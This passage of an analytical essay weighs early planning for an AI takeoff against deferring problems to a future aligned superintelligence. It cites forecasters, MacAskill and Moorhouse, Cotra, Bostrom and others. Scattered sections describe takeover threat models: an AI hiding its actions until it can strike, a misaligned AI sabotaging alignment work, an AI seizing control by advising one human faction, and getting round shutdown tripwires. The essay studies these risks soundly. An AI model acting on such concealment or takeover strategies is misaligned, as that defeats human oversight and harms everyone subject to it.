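The even odds in the example stand for ignorance about the future. Past forecasts give some idea of how ignorant people really are.

For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the most famous science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb went through 475 files of their nonfiction, and nearly all the predictions it scored looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thought this a decent result for writers who were mostly guessing, especially since many of Asimov's predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Getting half of such predictions right is much better than chance, because a detailed prediction can go wrong in many ways.

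Professional forecasters did about as well. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a book listing a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Kahn's biographer, as quoted by Coefficient Giving, called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

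The blogger Dan Luu, a much harsher marker, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. He gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86, so these scores depend a great deal on who does the marking. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of one field did better, but he chose those people from memory, which favours forecasters he remembered for being right.

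The kind of mistake forecasters make matters more here than how often they make it. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, though they often expected it too soon. They showed little ability to predict its long-term effects on society. A commenter gives the example of airships, which writers correctly predicted but also expected to capture cities and sink navies. Ball, too, is more confident about the technology than about its effects. He told 80,000 Hours that improved versions of 2025's models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but he couldn't say what kind of business AI companies would become.

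Plans for the transition depend mostly on social effects, such as who will hold power and what people will live on, so this record is a good reason to distrust detailed plans. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues for planning now, concedes that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the main challenges of the following century. But most of the forecasts in this record looked at least thirty years ahead. If takeoff is only a few years away, planners don't need to look nearly as far ahead, though they must also account for faster change.

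People who wait need some foresight too, because they have to recognise a problem while it is still small. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 because it was still less common than flu. Anyone watching for trouble from fast-improving AI could also underestimate how quickly a small problem will grow.

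### What people can do before they know

The worked example offers only two choices, but a government can also take steps that are useful whichever form AI takes. Suppose one such step is worth 3 either way and doesn't interfere with a later rule. Taking it and then waiting is worth 3 + 10p, which is always 3 more than waiting alone. The step may also increase p, the government's chance of acting in time. An increase from 30 to 50 per cent would add another 2, which equals the expected value of acting now.

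RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such measures "no regret" investments, meaning societies would benefit from them even if a given risk never appeared. RAND's researchers also found that the tools for handling a crisis have to exist long before it begins. Winter and Bullock propose hiring experts, testing advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. The burden can be very small. Under one reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months.

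Ball supports much of this, so he and the planners disagree less than they might seem to. They differ more over permanent institutions. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money on the government's ability to regulate, because they think even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. Ball might reply that creating a powerful agency is also a commitment, and that interest groups could take the agency over. Croy's objection applies too, because nobody can tell which abilities are worth building without some idea of what is coming. To count as "no regret", a measure has to remain useful even if the wrong people end up in charge of it.

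Governments can also write rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. A law could require outside inspectors at any company whose AI does most of its research. Legislators could debate the rule calmly, before anyone knew which company it would affect first. They would still have to choose the right trigger, and the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 shows how quickly a trigger can go out of date. But people who want to wait for evidence also need a trigger, at least in their own minds, because they have to know what would persuade them to act. Ball's was the arrival of reasoning models.

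Early rules can also be easier to correct. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, recommends pilot programmes, mandatory reviews and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. If these work, they bring governments closer to the case where waiting makes sense only if they have at least a 57 per cent chance of acting in time. But a company that has grown powerful by the time a law expires could block its renewal.

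Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign because neither knows who will win, and each would rather be sure of 20 per cent of the world's power than have a 20 per cent chance of all of it. If they wait until one of them has won, the winner will have no reason to share.

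A fast takeoff may also leave too little time to wait. Winter and Bullock argue that hiring specialists, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable may finish too late. Ball thought in 2025 that a shortage of computing power would hold AI companies back for at least five more years, and that a fully automated researcher wasn't very close. If the forecasters who now expect such a researcher in 2027 are right, p may be much lower than he assumed, at least for anything that needs a new institution.

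## The argument for leaving later problems to aligned superintelligence

Supporters of deferral expect to hand most of the planning over to an aligned superintelligence, so they think people should concentrate on aligning it. People who want to wait, by contrast, still expect to do the planning themselves once they can see what they are planning for.

### The argument step by step

MacAskill and Moorhouse state the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* before they criticise it. It runs roughly as follows:

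1. Any superintelligence that people build will be either misaligned or aligned.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and all other preparation will turn out to be useless.
3. If it is aligned, people will use it to solve the remaining problems, and it will solve them better than anyone could have done beforehand.
4. So work on those other problems makes no difference either way.
5. So only alignment deserves work now.

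Premise 3 is plausible only if "aligned" is used in the wider sense of pursuing what is good for people. An AI that merely does what its developers intend will solve other people's problems only if the developers ask it to.

But aligning an AI in the wider sense is a far bigger job, because somebody has to decide whose good counts and who may overrule the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president. Somebody must decide how sure it has to be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Lawyers and legislators have as much to contribute to these decisions as engineers, so working only on alignment would still involve a good deal of planning for the transition.

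Premise 2 has exceptions. A treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence until they know how to align it isn't alignment research, and it is most useful if misalignment is likely. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the character developers give an AI could matter even if alignment fails, because it could affect whether a misaligned AI tries to make a deal with people or overthrow them, and how good or bad the world would be if the AI won.

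Some people accept premise 2 so firmly that they think little else matters. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Greg Colbourn put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent, doubted that anyone can align a superintelligence, and called for a global moratorium. Moorhouse replied that a traffic accident on the way to a wedding would ruin the other preparations, but the couple still shouldn't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn thought a better comparison was a wedding where one of the couple is about to leave on a Mars mission that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap.

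Moorhouse also compared two people who agree about everything except the risk of takeover, which one puts at 60 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But the first should still value other preparation about 0.4 times as highly, because it is useful only if takeover is avoided, which the first thinks 40 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent. For someone who puts the risk at 90 per cent, as Colbourn does, the figure falls to about a tenth. Even then, other preparation could be worth some people's time if hardly anybody is doing it.

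Researchers also disagree about how much alignment work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If the optimists are right, more alignment work achieves little, and whether anything else deserves work depends entirely on premise 3.

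### Nine hours

The main support for premise 3 is a calculation. Suppose 100 researchers spend a year on some problem today, and AI later does the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years on it every year. The AI could do the 100 researchers' work in a thousandth of a year, so their work brings the solution forward by just under nine hours. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, once AI research effort matches human effort, it will grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, AI could do the same work in about twenty minutes one year later.

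This effect is called swamping. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it applies to some problems, such as searching by hand for new drugs. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, people searching today mainly affect the years before that happens. Even then, a small gain in time can be worthwhile. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, curing it nine hours sooner saves about 600 lives.

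The nine-hour figure also depends on how much AI labour goes to the problem. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, said in an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2026 that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 of them on safety. At that rate, 100 researcher-years of human work would bring a solution forward by a year. Work on many problems of the transition, such as how to restrain a government that no longer needs its citizens, is even less likely than safety research to earn a company money, so it might get fewer than 100 workers.

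The arithmetic treats every problem as an amount of thinking that someone has to do. It also assumes that the problem will still exist, and still be solvable, when the AI starts working on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse look for cases where these assumptions fail.

### Problems that arrive before the help

AI may be able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can help anyone work out how to govern it. More seriously, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI can take over a country more easily if it is helping people who already hold some power there.

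A supporter of deferral could answer that the people resisting a coup would have AI too. Cotra makes a similar point about cars, which made new crimes possible but also helped the police chase criminals. This is reassuring only if the defenders' AI is about as capable as the attackers'. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together when takeoff begins and to keep selling their best models, but she thinks a company that had pulled far ahead might keep its best systems to itself. Whether the defenders have comparable AI therefore depends partly on who has access to the best models, which governments can influence beforehand.

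People can also sometimes postpone a problem until superintelligence can help. For example, governments could agree to temporarily ban sending probes to settle space beyond the Solar System. That would give people time to consult superintelligence about how to divide up those resources before somebody takes them. Supporters of deferral have good reason to want such an agreement, since superintelligence can't help with a decision after someone has acted on it irreversibly.

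### Precedents and lead times

The best chance to influence some later problems comes early. Governments are setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many armed drones each country builds later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important agreement has remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

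But that treaty may have lasted only because nobody has had much to gain by breaking it. The temptation would be much greater if automated industry made resources in space worth trillions of dollars. A precedent probably helps most when several states of similar strength want a rule and need somewhere to start, and least against a state that can ignore all the others.

Lead time is how long an institution, law or agreement takes from first work to effective operation. Clever advice can't shorten all of it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A superintelligence couldn't have shortened that notice period, though legislators could have waived the rule. Treaties are harder to speed up, because no government can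 waive another's procedures or compel its trust.

People also need time to learn. If they remain in control after superintelligence arrives, they will make major decisions based on what they already know and believe. A minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion while it is happening may never catch up.

It also takes time to replace the people in charge. An American president serves four years, so a one-year takeoff that starts at a random moment has at least a three-in-four chance of beginning and ending under the same president, barring death or removal from office. Chief executives usually stay for years too. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should work now to get responsible leaders into these posts. But every faction thinks its own candidates are the responsible ones, and much of the effort rival factions put into elections cancels out. It is easier to agree on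 limits to what any office-holder may do, because people can support those limits without agreeing on who should hold the office.

### Agreements made before anyone has won

The early deal that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine between the United States and China works only if each side prefers a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. That depends on how much each side values additional power.

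Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race in which the winner takes everything. In the table, owning everything has a value of 1.

| How the state values its share | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Value of a certain 20% | Smallest certain share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size (linear returns) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| By the square root of its size (diminishing returns) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4% |
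| By the square of its size (increasing returns) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 45% |

If a rival has the other 80 per cent chance of winning, and both states have the diminishing returns in the table, both prefer any deal that gives the rival between 64 and 96 per cent. With linear returns, the only division both would accept is 80 to 20, and neither gains by it. With increasing returns, the rival would demand 89 per cent and the weaker state 45, so no deal is possible.

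Most people get strongly diminishing returns from their own income. US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, assume that these returns diminish considerably faster than they would under a square-root function. On that assumption, if the loser of the race kept 1 per cent, the weaker state would give up its chance of winning for a guaranteed share of only 1.6 per cent.

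However, governments want power for more than the income it brings. A government that wants to make its citizens rich, healthy and safe has diminishing returns to power, because a fifth of an enormously larger economy would pay for nearly everything its citizens could want. A government that wants to settle as many planets as possible may have roughly linear returns. One that considers its rival's regime evil may have increasing returns, if it cares mostly about leaving that regime with nothing.

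Even governments with linear returns may want a deal, because racing is dangerous. If a race has a one-in-ten chance of ruining both sides, the weaker state's chance of winning everything falls to 18 per cent and the stronger state's to 72. A deal could give each state a share of the world's resources equal to its chance of winning and still leave 10 per cent to divide between them.

It is much harder to say who would enforce the deal. Once one state has won, it will have no more reason to keep a promise to share than it would have to make a new one. If the takeoff is decisive, no court or alliance will be able to force it to share.

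Signing a deal can be worthwhile even if the other side might break it. Suppose both states have the diminishing returns in the table, agree to split everything 80 to 20, and intend to keep their word. The weaker state gains by signing if it believes there is more than a 31 per cent chance that the stronger one will honour the deal after winning. The stronger state needs to believe there is about a 47 per cent chance that the weaker one will. But a state that intends to cheat loses nothing by signing, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a state will keep the deal.

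MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments are very hard to make, and they hope that AI will help. Each state could train its AI systems to honour the treaty and let the other side's inspectors check how those systems behave. That would require reliable alignment, inspectors who can confirm it, and a way to stop the winner from retraining its systems afterwards. The inspection technology would have to be ready before anyone has won, which may leave only a short time to use it. States could instead exchange something valuable at the start, for example by putting part of each other's computing power on neutral territory. A winner could still seize it, but by then the other side would have had some use of it and perhaps some warning.

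The same reasoning is more convincing within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Courts, the legislature and soldiers who can refuse illegal orders could enforce that agreement for as long as they keep their power. But people already have a fair idea of who runs the leading AI companies and who commands the armed forces. Each year, those who expect to gain from a concentration of power have less reason to agree.

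### When help arrives, for whom and in what form

Premise 3 also assumes that people will ask a superintelligence for help and act on its advice. Officials could already take more advice from impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say that officials choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. Even if a superintelligence worked out how to prevent a war, the war might still happen because nobody in power listened.

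Early work can help people get useful assistance from AI sooner. Researchers can collect data on a particular problem and break it into questions that an AI can answer. Governments can change procurement and privacy rules that keep officials from using AI. In 2025, American and British civil servants who worked in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might soon largely run companies while governments lagged far behind, partly because people would doubt that handing political power to a machine was legitimate. During a takeoff, even a few months' delay could mean that help arrives after the decision has been made.

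Colbourn objected that bringing superintelligent help forward makes a takeover more likely, because nobody knows how to control such a system. Moorhouse answered that he wanted the help to come sooner relative to the problems, not to speed up frontier AI in general. Changing a procurement rule fits that aim fairly well. Paying developers to build better AI advisers is riskier, since the same improvements could make their models better at many other things.

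People can also influence who gets help from superintelligence. If only the heads of a few companies can consult it, everyone else will struggle to hold them to account, but if anybody can download it, terrorists can too. MacAskill and Moorhouse would give many people access while withholding dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon.

The AI's character also matters. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and suggest ways to win the next election, or it could question the politician's assumptions and refuse to help anyone seize power. Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms developers set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

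A supporter of deferral can accept nearly all of this, because getting good advice to the right people in time helps make deferral work. But they would then have to give up the claim that only alignment deserves attention.

### Whether early work has any effect

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it is right to leave problems to aligned superintelligence "in many cases, but not in all". Apart from drug discovery, he and Moorhouse would leave only nanotechnology and technologies that reshape what people want, both of which they expect late in the takeoff. Even for these two, they would like at least some people to become experts. They want people to prepare now for many other problems, including AI takeover, highly destructive weapons, concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, the treatment of digital minds, space, and lock-in, where an arrangement becomes so stable that later generations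 can't change it.

So many problems pass their test partly because the test is only whether superintelligence might arrive too late, not whether people today can do anything useful. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the opportunity to solve some problem will close before AI can help, and a 2 per cent chance that a project started now would solve it. The project then has about a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem that AI would have been too late to solve. That might be excellent value if the problem is grave and the project is cheap, but the project's chance of success matters as much as the chance that AI comes too late, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say much less about it.

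MacAskill's one piece of evidence is the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he attended in 2012 and 2013. He found them frustrating because he expected them to have little effect. He now thinks they were enormously influential, and that most people don't realise where the ideas in today's debate came from. This shows that a few people working early can change what others discuss a decade later. But it is a single success, picked in hindsight, and it concerned alignment, which even supporters of deferral think deserves early work.

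Changing the discussion didn't solve the problem, either. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, estimates in Patel's November podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Early work may still have improved those odds, since without it there might be fewer approaches and fewer people to try them, though no one can repeat the decade without that work to check.

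Deferral has no better track record, since superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Current systems give some evidence of what AI will be good at. Cotra finds that they help her friends in machine-learning research much more than they help her decide grants and think about strategy. She expects AI to lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, because developers can't easily check whether an answer is right. A fully general superintelligence would excel at these too, but it might arrive after people have made the important decisions.

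### Leaving alignment itself to AI

Alignment is an exception to the case for deferral, but many people now want AI to do much of that work too. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes automated alignment research as central to how he thinks people might solve the problem. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this plan.

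This plan differs from ordinary deferral because it would rely on early AI systems that are well short of superintelligence and that nobody could yet be sure were aligned. As Cotra describes it, companies would notice when AI begins to automate AI research and then move much of its labour from making AI more capable to aligning the next generation of systems, which would help align the one after that. Some of the labour would go to defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

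She thinks the plan can work only if there is a period of at least six months to a year when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet powerful enough to escape control. If an AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within weeks, people might not notice in time. The order in which abilities appear also matters. An AI might become very good at making other AIs learn faster while remaining poor at everything else, and then stumble on a design that quickly becomes a general superintelligence.

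The most obvious worry is that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work. Wiblin suggested that this makes alignment the worst task to give it. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted to take over would also have reason to do a bad job of defending people against bioweapons or helping them think more clearly. Developers therefore need ways to get honest work out of systems they don't trust. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little may allow the AI to take over.

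Even so, Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that companies won't carry it out. When AI starts to speed up research, each company will fear falling behind if it moves workers to safety research, and none has said what share of its AI labour it will move. An agreement among companies to use half their computing power for safety research might break antitrust law. A government could impose the same rule, but its inspectors would need to know enough to tell safety research from ordinary research that a company has relabelled. Cotra would rather companies raise the share gradually, so they don't have to transform themselves in the middle of a crisis.

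Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had earlier objected to saving safety work for the end. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (Byrnes 2023), he agrees that some work has to wait until people can study the systems they are worried about. But he argues that although researchers will know more by then, they will also be in a hurry, because a less careful competitor may be about to release a dangerous system.

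Byrnes also points out that hiring a hundred times as many people rarely makes work go a hundred times faster. New ideas depend on earlier ones, supporting tools take time to build and test, and newcomers need training. Researchers might discover that an AI is deceiving them but not know how to stop it. If they had to abandon the whole design and start again, they might not have enough time. Even if they found a solution, they would have to convince other people that it was right, and some scientists resisted evolution and plate tectonics until they died.

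These objections have less force against AI workers than against human ones. An AI can think faster and work alongside many copies of itself, so it could get through a long chain of ideas in less time. The copies also need no separate training. But Cotra agrees with Byrnes that numbers alone don't help much with deep theoretical problems. One of a hundred AIs may find the first insight, but then all hundred have to look for the second. Running experiments and building factories also take time, and human opinion may change no faster than it does now.

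One commenter on Byrnes's essay saw a possible advantage in starting the final stage sooner. With three leading companies, one of them focused on safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. If five less careful companies joined them before the final stage began, the share might fall to an eighth. The commenter stressed that the argument relied on many assumptions. It also assumes that a company known for caution would stay cautious under the pressure that Cotra describes.

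By November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies didn't slow down, and he hoped that AI would find a solution to alignment along the way. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argued that otherwise they might be unable to slow down later, even if they saw their systems going wrong, because someone else could steal the technology and carry on.

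Cotra would also lengthen the transition from perhaps one year to ten or twenty, with AI improving slowly throughout instead of stopping and then advancing suddenly. In the meantime, she wants people to start the work that AI will be least able to speed up. Her examples are stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, and making the idea of a treaty to slow AI familiar enough that governments will think of it when they need it.

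## The argument that a short, decisive takeoff makes planning unnecessary

Cotra's plan works only if takeoff leaves people time to use early AI. Some people think it won't. They expect takeoff to be so fast, and to leave one party so completely in charge, that today's plans for later laws, markets and institutions will have no effect.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Takeoff is over before institutions can respond.
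2. One AI system or one group ends up in control.
3. Nothing that people arranged earlier binds whoever is in control.
4. So plans for the institutions, markets or laws of the time after takeoff have no effect.

If this is right, it is a waste of time to work now on property law for space resources or on the rights of digital beings, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on both.

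A person can accept this argument without trusting AI. Deferral makes sense only if the superintelligence is aligned, but here plans for later institutions are just as useless if the winner is a tyrant. Unlike the swamping argument, this one also doesn't depend on how quickly AI could redo the planners' work. Even an excellent plan can achieve nothing, because nobody has to follow it.

The argument holds only if all three premises are true. Suppose someone gives the first an 80 per cent chance, the second 80 per cent if the first is true, and the third 80 per cent if the first two are. The chance that all three are true is then about 51 per cent, so plans for later institutions keep roughly half their value. Those plans become pointless only if each premise is close to certain.

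### Cultivated meat after superintelligence

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells, without raising or killing an animal. Some people who work on animal welfare expect AI to solve the technical problems, followed by a long political fight over whether the meat can be sold. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* lists work campaigners would still have to do, such as getting American and European regulators to approve cultivated meat and persuading Florida and Montana to permit its sale. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* gives an 80 per cent chance that somebody develops cultivated meat if transformative AI arrives. If somebody does, it gives about a 40 per cent chance that this or another method without living animals ends up supplying most meat, so the chance of both is about 32 per cent.

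Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, objects that this combines two incompatible futures. Either AI progress slows and campaigners carry on much as before, or superintelligence arrives and changes everything, including government. He quotes an analyst who saw no obvious way for AI to reverse the farm lobby's influence over bans on cultivated meat, and replies that it is hard to see how the politics of 2026 would keep any force at all.

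He accepts that nobody can forecast what governments will look like by then, but he thinks assuming they won't change is also a forecast, and a poor one. He suggests assuming instead that the first superintelligence becomes a world government and takes its values from the written constitution its developers gave it. He considers this unlikely, but more likely than no change. It is also easier to analyse, because it requires reading the constitution rather than considering what regulators would do.

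Several readers disagreed in the comments. Hazo argued that if AI is aligned, people will still be around, probably with their current tastes. Many want meat that seems natural and find cultivated meat weird, and AI might strengthen that preference as easily as weaken it. titotal doubted that every technology people have imagined will follow soon after human-level AI, and said that someone from 1965 would be baffled by a future where people carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets but no astronaut has gone further than the moon. Hodz thought AI might replace all programmers and still fail at laboratory work or personal care. Dickens called that virtually impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research.

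JamesÖz accepted that the future may be very strange but drew the opposite conclusion. In a very strange future, there is probably little anyone can do now to improve animals' lives, and campaigners have most of their influence in futures where less changes. On this reasoning, campaigners should leave a short, decisive takeoff out of their plans and keep working on food law in case the takeoff doesn't happen. Dickens agreed that planning for a future without transformative AI has value. He objected only to people who assume that AI will revolutionize technology but not politics.

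But JamesÖz's reasoning holds only if nothing people do now affects the strange futures, and Dickens doesn't believe that. He wants campaigners to ask which ways of aligning AI would be best for animals and how to avoid locking in bad treatment of them. Even if an aligned superintelligence were 90 per cent likely to care about animals anyway, he says, it could be worth paying to raise that to 91. So he argues against planning food law for after superintelligence, but not against other kinds of planning. Hazo could also still be right, because Dickens allows that people might keep control and rely on AI for most of the work, and a legislature could then still ban whatever it liked.

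### Three seconds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an extreme version of the first premise in a written debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing by 5 per cent a year, and then everybody to fall over dead in three seconds.

He was attacking Christiano's view that slightly worse AI with large effects will come before AI with enormous effects. Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see the change coming.

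Yudkowsky replied that a technology can improve smoothly while its effects don't. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain design, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the moon. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before it strikes. Regulation delays the visible effects further. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little until a later AI can get round the bureaucracy.

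This is a good reason not to rely on economic statistics for a warning. But governments can also watch the laboratories, as METR did when it measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Inspectors with access to a company could look for signs that takeoff had begun. They could do nothing with three seconds' warning, but they might be able to act if they found the signs even a few weeks before takeoff ended.

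Governments might also waste a longer warning. Yudkowsky's example was Covid-19, when rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. If he is right about how governments behave, the first premise could be true even of a takeoff that lasts a year.

A short takeoff is an odd reason to stop planning, because an institution that can't improvise has to rely on what it prepared. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and writes that humanity's fate would then "essentially depend[] on preparations previously put in place". At the slower end of that range, people might still manage an action that is elementary or planned in advance, such as opening the nuclear briefcase. If takeoff takes months or years, they still can't build new political systems or surveillance regimes, though they can use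 existing ones.

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, because no committee could meet in time. A government could require something similar of the largest data centres, such as shutting down unless inspectors renew permission every day. An AI that was already far more capable than its makers would probably find a way round this. The rule would be more useful in the first hours, or before takeoff started, when Bostrom thinks an outsider who saw it coming might still step in.

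So the first premise gives the argument little support by itself. If nobody can respond during takeoff, arrangements made beforehand matter more, unless whoever wins can undo them all.

### From short to decisive

A decisive takeoff gives the winner what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The winner might choose not to use this advantage, but using it to suppress rivals would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictator, an AI, a democracy, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

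Whether a short takeoff is decisive depends first on how its length compares with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop during the Cold War:

| Technology | Months between first and second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
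| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

With head starts like these, a one-week takeoff would be over before the second country began in all six cases. A six-month takeoff would overlap with the rival's in three cases, and a ten-year takeoff would overlap in all six. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that slow takeoffs will probably have several participants, and that a takeoff lasting months or a few years could involve one project or several.

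The follower may still lose even if the two projects' takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point where the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the first reaches the top and starts down the other side.

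The value of a smaller lead depends on how fast AI ability grows in the last stretch. Suppose an AI's ability grows a thousandfold over those three months, at a steady exponential rate. When the leader finishes, it is ten times as capable as a rival one month behind, but only about 26 per cent more capable than a rival three days behind, which is too small an advantage for conquest.

A tenfold lead may not be enough either. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only a modest share of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. (A project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredth of the increase to reach the same size.) Another participant answered that a project doesn't need to outproduce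 everybody if it can defeat a few armies or steal what it wants. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would seize a rich company's assets than that the company would get away with robbing the world.

He worried more about surprise. If AI research suddenly turned out to matter most, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He also thought people could make this much less likely by communicating clearly beforehand. If so, planning can affect whether the second premise comes true.

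The participants also argued about how Cortés, and later Pizarro, conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics attributed the conquests to disease and the many local people who joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on AI forecasts, replied years later that an AI would have allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and controlling everything by the end.

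The atomic bomb is a better example for those who doubt that a head start guarantees victory. Only the United States had it for 49 months, yet it didn't take over the world. One participant thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Either the lead wasn't decisive or the United States chose not to use it, and both possibilities count against equating a head start with victory. A superintelligence could presumably do more with a four-year lead than the Truman administration did, but that doesn't make victory nearly certain, except perhaps in a takeoff of hours or days.

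### What can bind a winner

The third premise follows from the second if "bind" means "force", because nobody can force a party that can overpower everyone else. But earlier arrangements can still affect what such a party does, either because it chooses to keep them or because they helped determine who it is and what it wants.

Conquerors sometimes keep the arrangements they find. Britain had complete military control of Quebec in 1774, and no court could have compelled it to restore French civil law there. Parliament did so anyway because it wanted the loyalty of the French-speaking population at a time when the colonies to the south were turning against Britain. Quebec still has a civil code. A human winner with an obedient AI might keep existing laws for similar reasons, or out of habit. The example offers little reassurance about a superintelligence acting for itself, which might need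 nobody's loyalty and could quickly draft a new legal code. It would keep the old one only if it had been made to care about it.

The winner's identity and aims are easier to influence. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. As Bostrom describes it, the scientists and engineers answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. That chain of command was in place before the bomb worked. If an AI project wins, its owners, its governing rules and the state it belongs to will also have been decided before takeoff.

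A defender of the argument might answer that shaping an AI's aims is just alignment, and that the argument concerns only institutions. That is partly fair, but alignment also involves legal and political decisions, which have to be made before takeoff if takeoff is short.

Planning might also change how likely a short takeoff is. In a note on the speed of takeoff, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that today's technical safety research should focus on fast takeoffs, because a fast takeoff would leave later researchers little time to add to it. But they think overall strategy shouldn't assume a fast takeoff, since people's choices may affect its speed. For example, safety researchers had argued against AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that it could be the better choice, because being hard to understand might also make it slower at improving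 itself. People who take a short, decisive takeoff as given overlook any plan that might prevent one.

### Letting the AI ask

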